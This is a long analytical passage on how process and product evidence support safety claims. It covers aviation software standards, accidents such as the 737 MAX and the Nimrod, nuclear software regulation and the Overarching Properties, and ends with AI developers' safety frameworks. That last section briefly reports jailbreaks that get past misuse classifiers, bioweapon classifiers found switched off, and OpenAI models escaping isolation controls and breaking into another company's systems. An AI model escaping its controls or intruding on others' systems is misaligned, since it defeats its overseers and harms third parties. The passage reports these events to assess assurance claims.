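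Daniels sees the same pattern in a list of computer-related incidents that Ladkin compiled. In most of them, the software did what its requirements specified. This reflects moderately well on DO-178B, because one would expect more accidents in which software violated its requirements if developers often failed to implement them correctly. It also means that making software match its requirements more closely could prevent only a small share of accidents. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link and want the industry to concentrate on them.

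But this makes their record less reassuring than it sounds, because it excludes the crashes at Warsaw and São Paulo and of the two 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 547 people. Excluding them is fair when the question is whether DO-178B achieves its own aim, but it would be misleading in a safety case for an aircraft. The claim there is that the aircraft is safe, and a mistake can make it unsafe whichever document contains the mistake.

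### Compliance as an answer to an accident

In April 2019, after the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, defended the aircraft's development. He told reporters that the company had checked and found that it had followed the design and certification steps that consistently produce safe aircraft. This is a process-compliance claim, and its warrant is the good record of earlier aircraft.

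The claim that Boeing followed the approved process is open to dispute. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with US prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But even if Boeing had followed every step, that would have shown only that it had not cut corners, and not that the aircraft was safe, when two had crashed within five months of each other.

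Such an accident is more worrying if the compliance claim is true. If the company broke the rules, the remedy may be to enforce them, but if it followed them and the aircraft was still unsafe, the rules let through at least one dangerous design and might let through others. The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reasoned this way in their final report of September 2020, which took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed and needed repair.

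Requiring a safety case does not always prevent this. The Nimrod that the Royal Air Force lost over Afghanistan had one. Fourteen men died when the aircraft caught fire soon after refuelling in the air. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review concluded that fuel had most likely reached a hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

BAE Systems had prepared the safety case in the years before the accident, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and so treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Anyone checking the Nimrod's safety should therefore have asked how many hazards were still open, as well as whether it had a safety case.

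## How can process evidence support an outcome claim?

An auditor can confirm that the developers of flight software met every DO-178C objective, but the people assessing the aircraft want to know how often the software will fail. No study has found a way to convert compliance with the objectives into a failure rate. Careful reviews and tests presumably have some bearing on how often software fails, though, so there should be some legitimate way to use evidence about them.

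Researchers have proposed two ways for process evidence to support an outcome claim. A group at the University of York wants a separate argument about the product, with process evidence in a supporting role. Others, many of them in London, treat good development as a reason to think that the software may have no dangerous faults, and combine the probability that it has none with test results.

### Chance and limited knowledge

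A required failure rate concerns the chance that a program fails, whereas assurance depends on what people know about it. Two copies of a program used in the same way have the same failure rate, but a buyer who has seen the test results has more assurance than one who received the program with no evidence about it.

Habli and colleagues, the York group, describe a practical problem this causes. A systems engineer gives the software team a target failure rate. The team can rarely confirm that it has met the target, so it reports instead that it followed the process for that level. The systems engineer learns little from this about the safety of the whole system.

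Their remedy is an argument about the product that starts from the target rate and relies on design features as far as possible. In their example, the software of an air-to-air missile must not launch it prematurely. Two differently built components guard against this, and both would have to fail for a premature launch, so each can have a less strict target than the 2 in 100 million that applies to the pair, though they do not quantify the relaxed target. No other design features lower the rate. The remaining evidence, from testing and from a mathematical analysis of each component's states, affects only confidence that the component works.

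The author then has to show that this confidence is "commensurate" with the rate the component must still meet. Nobody has a scale for comparing the two, and Habli and colleagues accept that the judgement will always be subjective. They aim for an argument that its author and its reader can both accept. The product argument therefore supports the claim that the component meets the rate, but doesn't establish it. It is still better than a certificate of compliance, because a reader who disagrees can point to the step that seems too weak.

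### Direct and backing evidence

If an argument about the product supports the main claim, process evidence only needs to show that the test results and proofs can be trusted. DO-178C's confidence argument does something similar for a whole standard. In *CAP 670* (2019), Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) applies the idea to air traffic control software by asking for both "direct" and "backing" evidence for each claim. The CAA made the software section mandatory in December 2002, although companies may propose other ways of meeting its objectives.

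Weaver and colleagues define direct evidence as evidence that the software meets a safety goal, and backing evidence as evidence that the direct evidence is soundly based. These are some of the CAA's examples:

| Source | Direct evidence | Backing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The software met the criteria for every relevant kind of behaviour | The test criteria interpret the requirements correctly, and the testing was independent of the design |
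| Service records | With 95% confidence, the failure rate is within the allowed limit | The software and its surroundings are the same or similar enough, and the records are complete |
| Analysis | There is a low probability of remaining faults | The developers followed their coding standards, and their ways of finding faults worked at each stage |

The distinction between direct and backing evidence is not perfectly sharp. The CAA lists the requirement that tests resemble real use as backing evidence in general, but as direct evidence when the claim is about reliability. The distinction is still useful because it prevents an author from offering only backing evidence. Coding standards and independent testers are not evidence that a radar display works unless someone presents the test results.

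Under the CAA's guidance, a safety requirement counts as unmet if some evidence contradicts the claim that the software meets it and nobody can resolve the contradiction, even if the backing evidence is good.

The amount of backing evidence depends on how much harm a failure could do. For the least critical requirements, the CAA accepts a competent organisation's statement that it chose its test criteria by some systematic best practice. For the most critical, an independent organisation has to assess the analysis. Testing alone can provide the direct evidence that less critical functions work, but for more critical ones the main direct evidence has to come from analysis of the design and code.

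An author still has to decide which facts about the process matter. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, suggest three questions about any item of evidence:

- Can this type of evidence support the claim at all? Tests can show that faults are present, but not that there are none.
- Can this particular item support it? A code review of the wrong version cannot.
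- Can people trust the item to do what the author expects of it?

Process evidence mostly answers the last question. Hawkins and Kelly go through everything that goes into a test and ask how it could go wrong. The testers might be incompetent, or might also be the developers. A tool might report a pass when the software has failed. Someone might have written down the wrong expected output, so that software with the same mistake passes. Each possibility calls for a specific piece of process evidence, such as a record that a second person worked out the expected outputs. This is stricter than a general claim of compliance, but it takes less work because the author can leave out any process fact that doesn't address a doubt about the evidence.

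### The brakes of an airliner

In 2013, Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid compared a prescriptive standard with an assurance case for the software of an aircraft's wheel-braking system. The example below uses invented and much simpler details to show how the parts fit together.

When the pilot presses the pedals, the software works out the pressure for each wheel and sends a command to the brakes. One hazard is that the brakes do not respond on landing. Part of the case might read:

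- **Safety claim:** late commands from the software do not cause a loss of braking on landing.
- **Requirement:** the software sends a command within 50 milliseconds of the pilot pressing the pedals.
- **Direct evidence:** an analysis of the code shows that the slowest route through it takes 38 milliseconds, and none of 2,000 simulated landings produced a late command.
- **Backing evidence:** the analysts worked on the version that will fly, their model of the processor is accurate, and people who had not written the software chose the landings, which included wet runways and broken wheel sensors.

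A team that followed DO-178B might produce the same timing analysis and tests, but it would present them under general objectives, such as that the code complies with its requirements and that the tests cover those requirements. Habli and colleagues want claims about the particular safety requirements instead. They add that arguing this way may reveal a need for evidence that no standard requires. Here, a late command is only one way to lose the brakes. The software might also wrongly register the aircraft as still in the air and ignore the pedals, so the case needs a claim about that too, with its own evidence.

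Hawkins and colleagues concluded that following a standard and making an explicit safety argument can complement each other. A developer who follows a standard still benefits from an argument that explains how the resulting evidence supports the safety of the particular system.

Assessing the argument does require more of the regulator, who has to look for bad reasoning and counter-evidence instead of auditing compliance with a list. Habli and colleagues expect good examples to learn from to be hard to produce, because successful safety cases contain commercial secrets, and developers may copy any published example as if its form were required. The argument could then become another compliance exercise, as the Nimrod safety case did.

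### The chance that there is no fault

Weaver and colleagues describe a third kind of evidence, reinforcement, which lets an author claim that a stricter target is met than direct evidence could support by itself. They say reinforcement must be about the product, and give service records as an example. The probabilistic approach, by contrast, lets evidence about the process provide some of this extra support.

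Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, brings together work on this approach by Littlewood, Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and others. Software can fail only if it has a fault, and careful development is a reason to think that it may not have one. Let q be the probability, in an assessor's judgement, that the braking software has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, let p be the chance that it fails on any given landing. Assuming that landings are independent, the chance of n landings without a failure is:

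> q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

The first term, q, is the probability that the software has no dangerous fault and so never fails dangerously. The second is the probability that it has such a fault but survives all n landings anyway. This second term shrinks as n grows, but the total never falls below q. If q is 90%, the software is at least 90% likely to get through the entire life of the fleet without a dangerous failure, which no feasible amount of testing could establish alone.

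Rushby uses the model to explain what regulators do. The chance of failure on a single demand is p(1 − q). Early nuclear regulators seemed to assume that the software was faulty, so they set q to zero and asked for enough testing to show that p was below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted that q was at least 0.9, showing that p was below 1 in 100 would have been enough, which cuts the clean tests needed for 95% confidence from about 3,000 to about 300. (Rushby admits to cutting corners here, since a full treatment has to keep chance and limited knowledge apart.)

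Aviation regulators seem to assume the opposite, that faulty software is certain to fail. To meet a target of one failure in a billion hours, q would then have to be 0.999999999, which Rushby calls "completely implausible". But official guidance also states the target in words, saying that catastrophic failures should be so unlikely that nobody anticipates one during the life of all aircraft of a type. Rushby suggests that a q of 0.9, or whatever probability "not anticipated" means, might be enough to meet the target in this form.

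### What testing adds

After m landings without a failure, the assessor should be more confident that the software has no dangerous fault. By Bayes' theorem, q rises to:

> q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^m]

Suppose that p is 0.001. The table shows the chance that the brakes will work without failure for their next 1,000 landings, for three values of q, before and after 3,000 failure-free simulated landings.

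| Initial q | Before testing | After 3,000 clean landings | After 3,000 clean landings, worst possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.937 | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.970 | 0.923 |
| 0.1 | 0.431 | 0.805 | 0.730 |

The tests help because faulty software would probably have failed them. With p at 0.001, it had only a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000. The clean result therefore makes the odds that there is no fault 20 times better, whatever they were to begin with. With q at 0.9, the odds go from 9 to 1 up to about 181 to 1. With q at 0.5, they go from evens to about 20 to 1. Both assessors are now much more confident, but the first still has nine times the odds of the second, because the tests multiplied both by the same factor. That is why the answer continues to depend on where q came from. (A single failure caused by the software would have reduced q to zero for that version.)

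Nobody knows p. An assessor could assign a probability to each possible value, but Rushby notes that such a distribution is hard to obtain and to justify to a regulator. Strigini and Povyakalo showed that an assessor who is willing to be pessimistic doesn't need the distribution. For any q and any number of clean demands, one value of p gives the lowest chance of survival, and the assessor can assume that value.

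The last column does this. The worst p is an intermediate value, because tests would have exposed the fault if p were large, and the fault would be unlikely to cause a failure in the next 1,000 landings if p were tiny. For a q of 0.9, the worst p is about 0.0003, which lowers the chance of survival from 0.997 to 0.989.

### Where does q come from?

The model requires a value for q but includes no method for estimating it. One interpretation of q is the share of programs with no dangerous fault among all those that teams might have written for the same requirements using the same process. Nobody has measured that share for DO-178C, so an assessor who sets q at 0.9 because the developers met the DO-178C objectives is assuming that the process works.

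Strigini and Povyakalo's result answers part of this objection. The assessor needs only one number from the process, the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and a 90% probability is much easier to defend than a failure rate of one in a billion hours. In a variant of the model that Rushby mentions, the software can still have faults, provided their chance of causing a failure is minuscule.

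How much testing helps depends on how long a period the claim covers. In the table, testing makes up for much of the doubt about q because the test was three times as long as that period. With 3,000 clean landings and a future of 100 million flights, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the process evidence. The worst-case chance of survival is then close to the initial q, because a fault could easily be rare enough to escape the tests and still common enough to cause a failure eventually.

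Rushby's answer is to look ahead in stages. Flight tests might include only 1,000 flights, while a fleet might make 100 million to a billion over its lifetime. But when a regulator certifies a new type of aircraft, it initially needs confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few of these aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they count as evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

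Rushby reports that for q above 0.9, the worst-case chance of survival is well above q if the clean record is more than a tenth of the total. If the record is exactly a tenth of the total and q is 0.9, the chance is only about 0.93.

By that rule, 1,000 clean test flights would cover the next 9,000, and 10,000 clean flights would cover the next 90,000. Five or six such steps would be enough to cover the life of a fleet.

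Rushby offers this as a plausible explanation of why aircraft certification has worked, and it probably is one. It also means that passengers are on board during the test from the first step. Across all the steps, a q of 0.9 still allows up to a 10% chance of a dangerous failure, and Rushby points out that a regulator who certified ten types on that basis should expect one of them to be faulty. The scheme therefore relies on airlines reporting incidents promptly and on regulators acting on them, as the FAA did when it grounded the Boeing 787 over its batteries in January 2013.

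There is also a question of which faults q covers. Rushby counts a system as free of faults only if four things are true:

- the requirements capture what the customer intended;
- the assumptions about the world are correct;
- the specification satisfies the requirements;
- the implementation satisfies the specification.

DO-178C covers only the last two. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the requirements and assumptions are right, and 95% sure that the software correctly implements them. If the two are independent, q for the whole system is about 0.90, and even perfect compliance with DO-178C could not raise it above 0.95. The A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw had a fault in this sense, although its software did what its requirements specified.

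### Two legs for nuclear software

British nuclear regulation requires evidence about both the process and the product. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant operator to pass a two-part test for most computer-based safety systems. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, calls the parts "production excellence" and "independent confidence building", and people in the industry call them legs.

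Production excellence means the developers worked well from the first specification to the finished system. They should have followed current technical practice, run a modern quality management system and tested every function. Compliance with a standard such as IEC 61508 is optional but helps a great deal, provided the operator justifies each departure from it.

For confidence building, a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different methods from the supplier's. The team analyses the code, checks the design and development process, and assesses the supplier's tests. It normally starts only after the supplier has finished its own checks, so that it examines the version the plant will use.

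ONR may expect less of one leg if the other is strong, but both have to be sound. ONR and nuclear regulators from other countries state in their common position that assessing software cannot be limited to testing the final code, because the quality of the methods used to specify, design and write it also matters.

ONR also limits what the two legs can justify together. For a single computer-based safety system, it will normally accept a claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands. Statistical testing can support such a claim, but under ONR's guide, the case for software should rest mainly on other methods. The guide has no rule for converting evidence from the two legs into a failure rate. Research for ONR has recommended more guidance on how confidence-building measures can support estimates of software reliability.

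### Are the legs independent?

ONR asks for different people and, where practicable, different methods, which makes it harder for a supplier to hide a fault or overlook its own mistake. The two legs may still tend to miss the same faults, in which case the second leg adds much less.

Suppose production excellence justifies a q of 0.9, and the independent team then finds nothing wrong. If the team would have found 90% of dangerous faults, its clean result raises q to 0.989. But the faults that remain after good development are likely to be the difficult ones. If the team would have found only 30% of those, q rises only to 0.928. These figures are invented, but the lower one is a reasonable concern because Knight and Leveson's programmers often made mistakes on the same inputs even though they worked separately.

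The legs can also share evidence. ONR does not expect anyone to repeat the supplier's statistical tests if an independent team has assessed them. This is reasonable because the tests are expensive, but both legs then depend on one set of results. For systems with modest targets, *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* lists the manufacturer's pedigree among the confidence-building measures. Pedigree is mostly a reason to trust the manufacturer's process, so an assessor who has already credited that process would be counting much the same evidence twice.

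ONR guards against some of this. If a supplier makes up for a weakness in its process with an extra check, the independent team may not simply repeat that check. The team could still analyse the code with a different tool.

Under the guide, a result in one leg can also change the assessment of the other. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine the development process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This also follows from the probabilistic model, because a q of 0.9 rested on the belief that this process rarely leaves dangerous faults behind, and the team's findings are evidence against that belief.

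### When a process premise adds support

A fact about the process raises q only if it is more often true of fault-free software than of faulty software. Suppose 95% of fault-free programs and 80% of faulty ones would pass an audit. Passing it would raise q from 0.5 to only 0.54. If 10% of faulty programs would pass instead, q would rise to 0.90. An audit that checks whether the right documents exist probably passes most faulty programs. An audit in which an engineer redoes a sample of the analysis should catch more of them.

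The fact also has to concern the kind of fault that would make the outcome claim false. Code review records are a reason to believe the braking software sends its commands within 50 milliseconds, but not that 50 milliseconds is fast enough to stop the aircraft on a wet runway.

An author also cannot count the same evidence twice. If an assessor set q at 0.9 partly because of the 3,000 simulated landings, the assessor cannot then use those landings to raise q to 0.994. The process premise would have to rest on other evidence, such as the reviews of the requirements or the developers' record on earlier projects.

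Finally, the records have to connect the process to the product that people will use. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* describes two measuring instruments that both lack paperwork. The maker of the first followed a disciplined process years ago but has since lost some of the documents. An assessor can fill much of that gap with tests, code analysis and field records. The maker of the second worked haphazardly and did not track versions, so nobody can be sure that the test results apply to the instrument on sale. More tests would help only if the maker could identify the version tested.

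## Can a regulator ask for properties instead of a process?

If process evidence matters only because it supports claims about the product, a regulator could ask for the product claims directly and let each company choose its evidence. In aviation, the best-known attempt is the Overarching Properties, a set of three statements. A group from regulators, NASA and industry began work on them at an FAA workshop in December 2015. Holloway, whose reconstruction of the argument in DO-178C was a forerunner of the properties, wrote the defining document, *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). Under this approach, a product with all three properties deserves approval, however its developers built it. But nobody has found a way to show the properties without evidence about the process.

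### The three statements

- **Intent** means that "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior."
- **Correctness** means that "the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior", at least "under foreseeable operating conditions."
- **Innocuity** means that "any part of the implementation that is not required by the defined intended behavior" (an unused function, say) "has no unacceptable impact."

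The desired behaviour consists of the needs and constraints stakeholders have expressed, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the record of these, usually a set of requirements. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

Suppose an airline wants a warning when its cargo hold gets too cold, and has told the designers that it will carry tropical birds, which need at least 15°C. If the requirements set the warning at 5°C, the product lacks Intent. If they set it at 15°C but the programmer confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit, the product lacks Correctness. If a leftover switch can turn the warning off, the product lacks Innocuity.

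Despite its name, Intent is a relation between the record and the stakeholders' needs, not a claim about what the designers meant. Holloway points out that calling the properties Angie, Deanna and Trish would change nothing. A reviewer can check Intent by going through the needs one at a time. If the birds are missing from the record, Intent is false, however much the designers cared about them. Intent also requires completeness, whereas no DO-178C objective directly calls for complete high-level requirements.

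However, Intent covers only needs that somebody has expressed. If the airline never mentioned birds and the safety assessment overlooked them, a 5°C requirement could satisfy Intent even though the birds would freeze. Applicants may assume that the stakeholders know enough to express what they need. Holloway explains that people in aviation have long inferred such competence from success in following the guidelines, which is process evidence.

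Holloway also assumes, without showing, that the three properties are sufficient. Starting in 2016, supporters challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but still should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a critic names a hazard that everyone overlooked, supporters can blame the safety assessment, and the properties do not cover the quality of that assessment.

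### Why the process comes back

Holloway imagines an oracle called Quinn, who always answers truthfully when asked whether a product has a given property. A regulator who could consult Quinn would not need to know anything about how the company built the product. Real regulators have no such oracle, so Holloway expects that they will still need insight into the process.

The document therefore restricts how an applicant may show that the properties hold. The applicant must define and follow a process for ensuring them, keep all the evidence under version control, and show Intent more rigorously when a failure would be worse. The applicant may choose the process, and a company trying this route for the first time could simply propose to comply with DO-178C.

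### A drone that predicts its own movements

In *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, Daw, Beecher and colleagues wrote such arguments for part of a drone's collision avoidance software. This part is a mathematical model that estimates the drone's movements from sensor readings, so that the controller can steer around obstacles. DO-178C fits the model badly because developers would have to write and test detailed requirements for the inner steps of the calculation, although only the final estimates matter. Daw and colleagues propose using the Overarching Properties for the model and DO-178C for everything else.

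They compare the on-board model with a more accurate one that needs too much time and memory to run in flight. Engineers calibrate this reference model with data from real drones. The Intent argument has premises that the reference model is highly accurate, that the on-board model is as accurate as the controller needs, and that its requirements cover abnormal inputs, memory and timing. The Correctness argument claims that the finished software meets those requirements. For accuracy, it has four premises:

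- The test cases cover all the conditions in which the drone may fly.
- The team has collected the software's outputs from those tests.
- It has identified every output that falls outside a conservative margin.
- None of those outputs makes the controller unsafe.

These tests measure only the distance between the two models. As an invented example, suppose the reference model gives the drone's speed to within 0.2 metres per second, and the on-board model stays within 0.3 of the reference. The on-board model is then within 0.5 of the true speed. If the reference were wrong by 2 metres per second, the on-board model could pass every test and still give the controller a speed that is wrong by about as much. The argument therefore needs a separate branch on how engineers adapted, calibrated and validated the reference model, so part of that model's development history becomes evidence for Intent.

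For Innocuity, Daw and colleagues first assumed that the software did nothing beyond its requirements. They then looked for reasons to doubt this and turned each one into a premise. One premise concerns known faults that the team has decided to leave in a release, and another concerns numerical instability, which can arise when a program approximates continuous motion in small steps. The safety assessment has to cover these behaviours and find none of them unacceptable.

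Approval also still involves checking the development process. The applicant submits a planned argument along with the same certification plan that DO-178C uses, and the regulator replies with rebuttals until the two agree. Quality assurance staff then check that the developers carried out their plans and that the final argument matches the agreed one. Daw and colleagues list the types of evidence they would use, such as test reports and reports on the model, but give no results. Their study illustrates well what an argument would look like, but it does not establish that the drone's software has the properties.

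### A neural network on the runway

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) took on a harder case in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a July report for the FAA. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft pointed along the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras feed three neural networks, each of which estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A flight management computer combines the estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic, so they treat the system as Level A.

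Paul and colleagues used a network that other researchers had trained on flight-simulator images showing one type of aircraft on one runway. There were 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The network's average squared error on the test images was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. Paul and colleagues used the network to find out what the arguments would need, not to show that it was fit to fly.

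Developers of ordinary software can trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can reliably do this for the parts of a neural network. Paul and colleagues therefore require the training data to include all known input variations that can affect the network's output, except deliberate attacks. This is a requirement on the process, although its purpose is to make the product handle noisy or tilted images. They also want the final test data to be independent of the development data, because otherwise the network might do well only on the test images. An assessor with only the finished network could not check either condition.

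Innocuity is difficult for the same reason, since nobody can point to the part of a network that the requirements do not need. Paul and colleagues ask engineers to identify every behaviour of the network that could contribute to an unacceptable impact, including a wrong answer to an unfamiliar image. A requirement on either the network or the equipment that uses its output must address each behaviour. For example, the flight management computer must announce a failure when all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row.

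That safeguard would not catch a mistake that all three networks share. If they had learned from similar images, they might make the same mistake at night and raise no alarm, much as Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same inputs. Paul and colleagues chose the safeguard only as a simple illustration. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove that all the failure conditions have been found. They also leave open how to quantify a network's failure probability and how to test efficiently whether a dataset represents real conditions. Until these questions are answered, an argument of this kind cannot support a numerical outcome claim.

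### Who judges the arguments?

The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 looking for criteria that assessors could apply. Some criteria concerned the properties of the product itself, and others concerned whether an applicant's process would ensure those properties. European case studies found deficiencies in both approaches, so the group turned to explicit arguments, which somebody has to judge.

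Regulators have told researchers they doubt that asking for properties is practical. Daw and colleagues expect that assessment would be slow and inconsistent if every applicant used its own format for its argument. They suggest creating a library of approved argument patterns and using the properties only where existing standards work badly. Patterns would probably make assessment more consistent, but applicants might copy one that does not fit their product. The approach also requires skill. An argumentation specialist and an experienced certification expert did most of the work on the drone arguments, and regulators would need people who could find the flaws in such arguments.

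In *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, Wasson and Holloway (2022) respond to the complaint that the Overarching Properties are too high-level to be useful. They say the properties state the goals that any demonstration of safety should achieve, and are not a replacement for DO-178C. In their view, a written argument helps the applicant and the regulator negotiate until they agree, though both will need training.

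Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a 2025 conference paper, answer five misconceptions:

- **The properties are new concepts.** They are a new way of expressing principles that aviation already follows.
- **They are too abstract to be practical.** Engineers have applied them in 14 case studies, from autopilots to code generators and neural networks.
- **They apply only to aviation.** Only a few phrases in the definitions and constraints are specific to aircraft.
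- **They are compatible with checklists.** An applicant has to justify its objectives as well as the activities that meet them.
- **They are the same as system properties such as robustness.** The robustness a system needs belongs under Intent, and the tests for it under Correctness. What happens with inputs beyond the tested range belongs under Innocuity.

The case studies show that engineers can write these arguments. In one, about a neural network that monitors an aircraft battery, the researchers could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because their data were not representative enough. This is encouraging, since a method that every product could pass would be useless. But Daw and Holloway do not report that a regulator has approved any of the 14 products based on its argument.

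In their answer about system properties, they also allow an applicant to show Correctness by following a development process that systematically ensures it, instead of showing that the finished product meets its specification. They note that many standards already work this way because experience has shown that certain processes are sufficient. This is a reasonable defence of an established process, but it is much weaker for new technologies, where there is little experience to draw on and where they mainly recommend using the properties.

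### What regulators accept now

The Overarching Properties are not yet an official route to approval. Paul and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the FAA and NASA were considering them as a foundation for one, and their report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. Holloway expects that companies will be free to keep using DO-178C even if the FAA adopts the properties.

*Criteria for accepting alternative standards to ED-12C/DO-178C and ED-80/DO-254* (2023), published by the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, contains twenty criteria for deciding whether another standard is good enough. (DO-254 is the equivalent of DO-178C for electronic hardware.) A company might, for example, want to use a component that its supplier developed to another industry's standard. To write the criteria, the task force asked what each activity in the existing standards achieves and why anyone should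 do it. Each criterion comes with a rationale, which is an improvement on DO-178C.

Like the Overarching Properties, the criteria cover complete and correct requirements, verification against those requirements, and the detection of unintended functions. But each criterion concerns a process, and most begin "A defined process ensures that". This makes sense because the regulators are judging a standard, which has no finished product to test. If a standard fails part of a criterion, somebody has to make up for the gap before a company can use the standard for safety-related equipment.

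EASA and the FAA exclude AI and machine learning from the criteria, on the grounds that these raise problems well beyond development assurance. Separate guidelines for machine learning in aircraft are in preparation, and SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation on them, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

### Turning the steps of ISO 26262 into claims

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems, mostly describes steps for developers to follow. In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues at McMaster University and Toyota tried to turn those steps into an argument. Their example was adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead.

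One of their principles, "Flip-It", turns each step into a claim and reverses the order, so the last step becomes the top claim because it depends on the earlier ones. They could apply this to 218 of the standard's 349 core requirements. The table shows four steps in their original order, with invented claims about the cruise control for comparison.

| Step in ISO 26262 | Claim after Flip-It | Claim about the cruise control |
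|---|---|---|
| Define the item | "Product is defined as an item" | The definition covers all the conditions in which people will use it |
| Start the safety life cycle | "Safety plan exists, and is refined if necessary" | None |
| Analyse the hazards | "Safety goals are verified" | Meeting the safety goals would prevent every foreseeable hazard |
| Write the functional safety concept | "Functional safety concept is verified" | If every part meets its safety requirements, the system meets the safety goals |

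The functional safety concept contains safety requirements that are derived from the safety goals and assigned to parts of the system. The claim that it "is verified" literally means that somebody has checked it, so a signed review record could establish the claim even if the reviewer missed a serious mistake. Read more generously, the claim means that the concept is correct. It is then about the design but not the car, since the factory may install software that does not follow the concept. Rewording a process step as a statement that can be true or false therefore does not make it a claim about the product.

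Other parts of Chowdhury and colleagues' template do better, such as the claim "Implementation complies with its requirements within tolerance", which is close to Correctness. Testing always supports this claim, and mathematical analysis can too.

Chowdhury and colleagues also discuss the claim that all hazards are mitigated, which is useful only if the developers have identified all the hazards. No test of a car can show that a list of hazards is complete. They therefore require an argument that the search for hazards was thorough, that its results show further hazards are unlikely, and that the people who did it had the right expertise. The first and third premises are about the process, and it is hard to see what could replace them.

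## What do AI developers assert about their models?

Makers of aircraft and cars can claim to have followed a shared standard. Each AI developer mostly writes its own rules for the dangers that worry developers most, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The developer publishes these rules as a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its main one the Preparedness Framework.

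These frameworks consist largely of promises, but they and the reports that accompany new models contain all four kinds of claim. They include some measurements, usually of how a model performs in a test and rarely of how often people are harmed.

### Safeguards that aim to prevent misuse

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The third level, ASL-3, is mainly meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In October 2024, while still planning these safeguards, the company wrote that they "are being designed to prevent misuse", according to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026). It activated them in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) states that the standard "aims to prevent misuse". Both are design-intent claims, so they would still be true even if someone tricked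 Claude into helping make a weapon.

The 2025 report also states that the safeguards make the models harder to misuse and steal, which people can test. The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic pays outsiders who find a "jailbreak", a trick for getting past the classifiers.

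By July 2026 the wording had become more specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", so a tester could compare the new ones with the old. Anthropic also expects to have a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot guarantee this because attackers adapt.

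*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Nobody could have discovered this by trying to jailbreak the public version of Claude. Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and in this case the disclosure was more useful to readers than any statement about design.

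OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past "controls intended to isolate them" and broke into another company's systems. The phrase is still true after the failure because it describes only what the controls were meant to do, just as "designed to be fail-safe" was still true of the blowout preventer after it failed.

### Claims to have followed a process

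Some process-compliance claims refer to outside standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a security programme "aligned with ISO 27001", an international standard for managing information security. "Aligned with" is a weaker claim than "certified to", so a customer can ask whether an accredited auditor has certified the programme.

More often, the process is the company's own. Anthropic says that about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A good result would show that Anthropic wrote its reports on time and sent them to the right people, but not that the reports were correct.

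### If-then commitments

Many of the promises are conditional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls "if-then commitments" a key part of the frameworks. In its example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer will add security measures, restrict how people can use the model and monitor it in real time.

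The "if" part is about the product, and tests can help settle it, while the "then" part is a promise about the company's conduct. Neither part includes a claim that the promised measures would be enough, so a developer needs a separate argument for that, just as DO-178C needs a warrant for the claim that its objectives are sufficient.

A company automatically keeps an if-then commitment while the condition is false. To check whether the company kept it, a reader therefore has to know what the model can do, and the developer usually has most of that evidence. The condition can also depend on competitors. Meta's commitment applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a particular threat. If that wording is taken literally, no model could meet the condition once another company had released one with the same ability.

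### Claims about the level of risk

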